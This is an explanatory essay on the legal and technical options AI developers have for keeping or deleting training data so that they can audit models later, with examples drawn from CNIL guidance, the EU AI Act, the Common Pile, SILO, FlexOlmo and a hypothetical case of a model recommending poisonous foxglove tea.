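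Keeping data can also create extra work. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) makes retraining the default response when someone validly asks a developer to erase their data from a model that falls under the GDPR, "provided you still hold the training data". The developer may retrain periodically, within about three months, or use output filters instead if it can show that retraining would be disproportionate. A developer that has deleted its data avoids this default, which is a legal reason not to keep an audit copy. But a copy helps the person making the request, because the developer can look them up in it and judge whether the model may have memorised something about them.

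Bias checks have a firmer basis, since the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* is law. It now permits organisations that only use an AI system, as well as developers, to use sensitive data for these checks, but it doesn't require anyone to look for bias. In the recitals, the EU describes finding and correcting bias as a "substantial public interest", and gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 two EU data-protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS, recommended that the proposal limit such checks to what is strictly necessary, and the final text does so. The permission covers only bias, so a developer searching patient records for a backdoor would need a different legal ground.

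### Copies, records and custodians

| What to keep | Status | Main legal obstacle | What engineers could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted copy with an end date | Guidance, from CNIL | The developer must show that it needs the personal data, and a licence may forbid it | All four kinds of inspection until the end date |
| A copy held by an independent custodian | Proposal; some research groups already control access to collections they hold | The custodian may need its own legal ground | All four, if the custodian allows the necessary computing |
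| A manifest | Partly law, since the AI Act requires records of origin for high-risk systems; also guidance and common practice | Usually small, though an address or file name can identify a person | Trace sources and recognise a document that someone else supplies |
| Gradients saved before deletion | Proposal; Cheng and colleagues estimated the storage | They may reveal some of the text | Influence analysis, without reading the documents |
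| A copy kept under an exception for safety audits | Proposal; neither the EU's copyright directives nor the AI Act contains one | Legislators would have to create it | All four, but no further training |

A developer that holds its own sealed copy can open it at any time, and may be tempted to if the data would improve its next model. An independent custodian, such as a university or an archive, could hold the copy instead and open it only for an agreed audit.

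Making the custodian independent of the developer raises legal problems. A body that holds personal data on the developer's behalf is a processor under the GDPR and must follow the developer's instructions, as CNIL explains. If the developer told such a custodian to delete the copy during an investigation, the custodian would normally have to comply. A custodian that decides for itself who may inspect the data is more likely to be a controller, and would then need its own legal ground for holding the data. The EU AI Act probably rules out a custodian for sensitive data that a developer uses under Article 4a, because it does not allow other parties to access that data.

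Idahl and colleagues let named researchers use their collection of German university pages to repeat a study. This shows that controlled access is workable, but the group that collected the text also holds it. Under the EU's 2025 regulation on health data, public bodies will instead control access. From 2029, they will let approved users analyse health records inside secure environments and take away only anonymous results. This is close to what the pneumonia company would need, although someone would still have to preserve the exact version of the records that its model was trained on.

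If nobody may keep the documents, the developer can save their gradients before deleting the text. It can then use the gradients, the finished model and a saved estimate of the loss curvature to answer new questions about how the documents influenced the model. If it saved only influence scores, it could answer only the questions it had thought of before the deletion. However, the gradients are specific to one version of the model and become less reliable as the developer trains it further.

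A legal exception for audits would be harder to arrange. EU countries can't add one to their own copyright laws, because the 2001 directive has a closed list of exceptions. An audit exception would also need protection from contract terms, or publishers could override it in their licences. The 2019 directive gives that protection to the mining exception for research organisations, but not to the general one that companies use. An audit exception also wouldn't affect privacy law, so the developer would still need a legal ground for keeping any personal data in the copy.

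### Using data that anyone may copy

Some developers avoid most of the copyright problem by training on works whose owners allow copying or whose copyright has expired. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, wikis, old books and transcripts of more than 1.1 million YouTube videos. They released the collection, the filtered version they trained on, the code and the model checkpoints. Anyone can search the text for foxglove tea without asking permission. An earlier collection, the Pile, contained a lot of unlicensed text, and copyright complaints forced copies of it offline.

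Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, both called Comma, on their data. They trained the first on 1 trillion tokens, and it beat models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It was especially good at code and weaker at common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs or hobby pages.

But the rival models dated from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the tests. For the second Comma model, the team doubled the training to 2 trillion tokens by repeating the same mixture, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. To match the nearly six trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3, a developer would have to repeat the data much more or find other text.

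Open licences aren't always genuine, because people sometimes repost copyrighted work under a free licence they had no right to give, a practice called "license laundering". To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. They then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a notice may apply to only one picture on a page. They left out several popular sources whose licences they didn't trust, and they acknowledge that some mistakes may remain.

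Privacy is the bigger gap. Before training, the team used pattern matching to remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but names and many stories about identifiable people remain in court decisions, forum posts and chat logs. An open licence doesn't give permission from the people an author wrote about, only from the author. As with LAION's lists, nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

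Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in 2025. Its developers trained on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available data, not only openly licensed works, and excluded sites that had later opted out of AI crawling. They reported results close to those of the best fully open models on multilingual tests. They also tried to filter out personal information, but no filter can reliably recognise every sentence that identifies someone.

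### Models with removable parts

Developers can also lower legal risk by keeping risky data in a removable part of the model. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) state this legal aim openly in *SILO Language Models*. They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text and trained small models (1.3 billion parameters) on parts of it. They put copyrighted books, news and other risky text in a separate datastore, which the model consults while it writes but never trains on.

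In the better of their two versions, the software looks for places in the datastore where the preceding words resemble the current ones, and checks which word came next. It then mixes this with the model's own prediction. If $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the datastore, the probability of a word $w$ is

$$P(w)=\lambda\,P_{\text{store}}(w)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{model}}(w)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, the datastore gives "foxglove" a probability of 80%, and the model alone gives it 1%. The combined probability is about 25%. If the developer deletes the forum post about foxglove tea and no similar passage mentions foxglove, it falls to 0.7%.

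Min and colleagues tested the effect of removing the seven Harry Potter books from SILO's datastore. Removing them took away most of the datastore's benefit, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. SILO's perplexity on each book averaged 12.9 when the datastore held the other six, 16.5 when it held other books but no Harry Potter, and 17.4 with no datastore.

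SILO is also easy to inspect. An engineer can read the datastore and see which passages contributed to a word in the model's output. After a deletion, the weights contain nothing learned from the deleted text, so no unexplained behaviour from it should remain. However, the model answers more slowly, and the developer must store complete copies of copyrighted works for as long as the model uses them. Min and colleagues say that the design doesn't remove all legal risk. They also did not explicitly filter personal information out of the licensed text, and whatever the model learns from that text is in its weights.

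FlexOlmo makes removal easy in a different way, but it can leave the developer with nothing to read. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, name HIPAA, the GDPR and intellectual property among the reasons that organisations can't share data. Their method works as follows:

1. A coordinator trains a model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new module, called an expert, and trains it on its own data. The public part stays fixed, so that modules from different owners will still work together.
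3. The owners send their modules to the coordinator, but not their data.
4. The coordinator combines the modules. A component called a router decides which ones to use for each token and how much weight to give them.

If the router gives module $M_i$ a weight of $g_i$, the combined output for an input $x$ is

$$y=\sum_i g_i\,M_i(x)$$

The coordinator removes an owner's data by deleting that owner's module. If the public module has a weight of 0.5, a gardening forum's module 0.3 and a newspaper's 0.2, deleting the forum's module raises the other two weights to 0.71 and 0.29, so that they still sum to 1. This removes everything the model learned from the forum's data without retraining, unless another owner had the same text.

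Shi and colleagues tested this with seven collections that stood in for private data. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller test with four modules, it scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, using twice as much computing power, scored 51.5. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks.

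The coordinator can thus remove a module easily but may be unable to read any of the documents it was trained on. If the model recommends foxglove tea, the coordinator can switch off one module at a time and see when the advice stops. This test would be easy and informative but not conclusive, because switching off one module also changes how the router uses the others. It would also identify only the data's owner, so the coordinator would still have to ask the forum to search its own posts.

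In an optional step, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the coordinator uses them to adjust the router. The coordinator could read these documents to learn roughly what the private data are about, but not what errors the private data contain.

The module also leaks a small amount of text. Shi and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether a model could continue them almost word for word in at least one of ten attempts. The mathematics module's model alone did so for 1.6% of the documents and the combined model for 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. An auditor would learn very little from such fragments, but an owner with patient records would still want to prevent the leak. For private data, the researchers recommend training the module with differential privacy, which would leave the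 coordinator with even less to inspect.

### Thirty days to stop using a dataset

Suppose a developer's licence to use two million articles from a gardening publisher is about to end. The developer may keep the model it has trained, but within 30 days it must stop using the articles and delete its copies. Fourteen months later, users report that the model recommends tea made from foxglove, which is poisonous.

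| What the developer kept | What it can find out about the advice | Position under the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only that the model gives it | Safe |
| A manifest | Which articles the model trained on, and whether a copy from the publisher is the same version | Usually safe, if the manifest contains no text |
| Gradients and a manifest | Which articles to ask the publisher for first | Unclear, unless the licence mentions gradients |
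| A sealed copy | What every article said about foxglove | A breach, unless the publisher agreed |

Saving the gradients would take little storage or compute. Cheng and colleagues estimate a petabyte for 60 billion sequences, or about 17 kilobytes each, so two million articles would need about 34 gigabytes if each were one sequence. At 1,000 tokens per article, the dataset has two billion tokens, or one three-thousandth of a six-trillion-token training mix. Computing the gradients would take roughly that share of the original training compute.

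The developer could use the 30 days like this:

1. In the first week, its lawyers check whether a lawsuit obliges it to preserve the articles, and exactly what the licence tells it to delete. Engineers stop any new training on them and find every copy, including token files and the samples that colleagues saved for debugging, which CNIL singles out as needing careful tracking.
2. Over the next two weeks, engineers run the checks that need the text. They search for known kinds of dangerous advice and for strange repeated phrases, read a random sample, and write down what they found.
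3. During the same two weeks, they fingerprint each article, both as the publisher delivered it and as the model read it. They also save the gradients and record how often the model trained on each article.
4. In the last week, the developer asks the publisher to keep a fixed copy of the articles and to supply particular ones if a safety problem comes up. Then it deletes its own.

The publisher is in many ways the obvious custodian because it already owns the articles and needs no new exception to keep them. When the foxglove reports arrive, the developer can use the gradients to rank the articles and request the top 20. A publisher is much more likely to agree to that than to hand back all two million. The developer could then use the fingerprints to check whether those 20 are the versions the model was trained on.

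This could still fail. The ranking may miss the right articles, and the developer may have updated the model since it saved the gradients. The publisher could also go out of business or be unwilling to help if it suspects the developer will blame it for the advice.

For a general chatbot, the gradients, the manifest and the publisher's promise are probably the best choice. If the model gives medical advice, the developer should try hard to get permission for a sealed copy, because a plain search for "foxglove" is much faster and more reliable than any ranking. The best time to ask is before signing the licence, which could include a clause naming the holder, the end date and the permitted checks, and saying whether gradients count as copies. Without such a clause, a deletion duty as broad as Anthropic's, which covers every copy derived from the original files, might leave the developer arguing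 about what it may keep.

### Objections to keeping a copy

Publishers have good reason to doubt that a copy kept for audit would stay sealed. The Authors Guild feared that Anthropic might reuse its pirated books by mistake, and an audit copy carries the same risk. A custodian with its own key, a log of every access and a ban on further training would reduce that risk. The ban needs careful wording, though, because auditing the sealed articles can involve training a new model on them, such as a filter that helps engineers find bad advice.

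A publisher may also object that the developer gets a safer product from articles it no longer pays for. The simplest reply is to pay for the audit copy. The fee could be much lower than for a training licence, since the developer would rarely or never open the copy. This reply is much weaker for pirated books, because the owner never agreed to any copy.

Any stored copy may leak, and a court can order a company to hand it over, whatever the company promised its users. Encryption and a short retention period help with leaks, but much less with court orders. A developer could reduce the harm by keeping only the data most likely to matter in an audit, such as the fine-tuning examples, and replacing names with codes.

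Erasure requests are harder to handle, because a sealed copy can't both honour them and match the data the model learned from. In most cases the developer should remove the posts from the copy and record the removal in its deletion log. The woman who wrote about foxglove tea under her own name would then get the erasure she asked for, and an engineer would lose one post out of millions.
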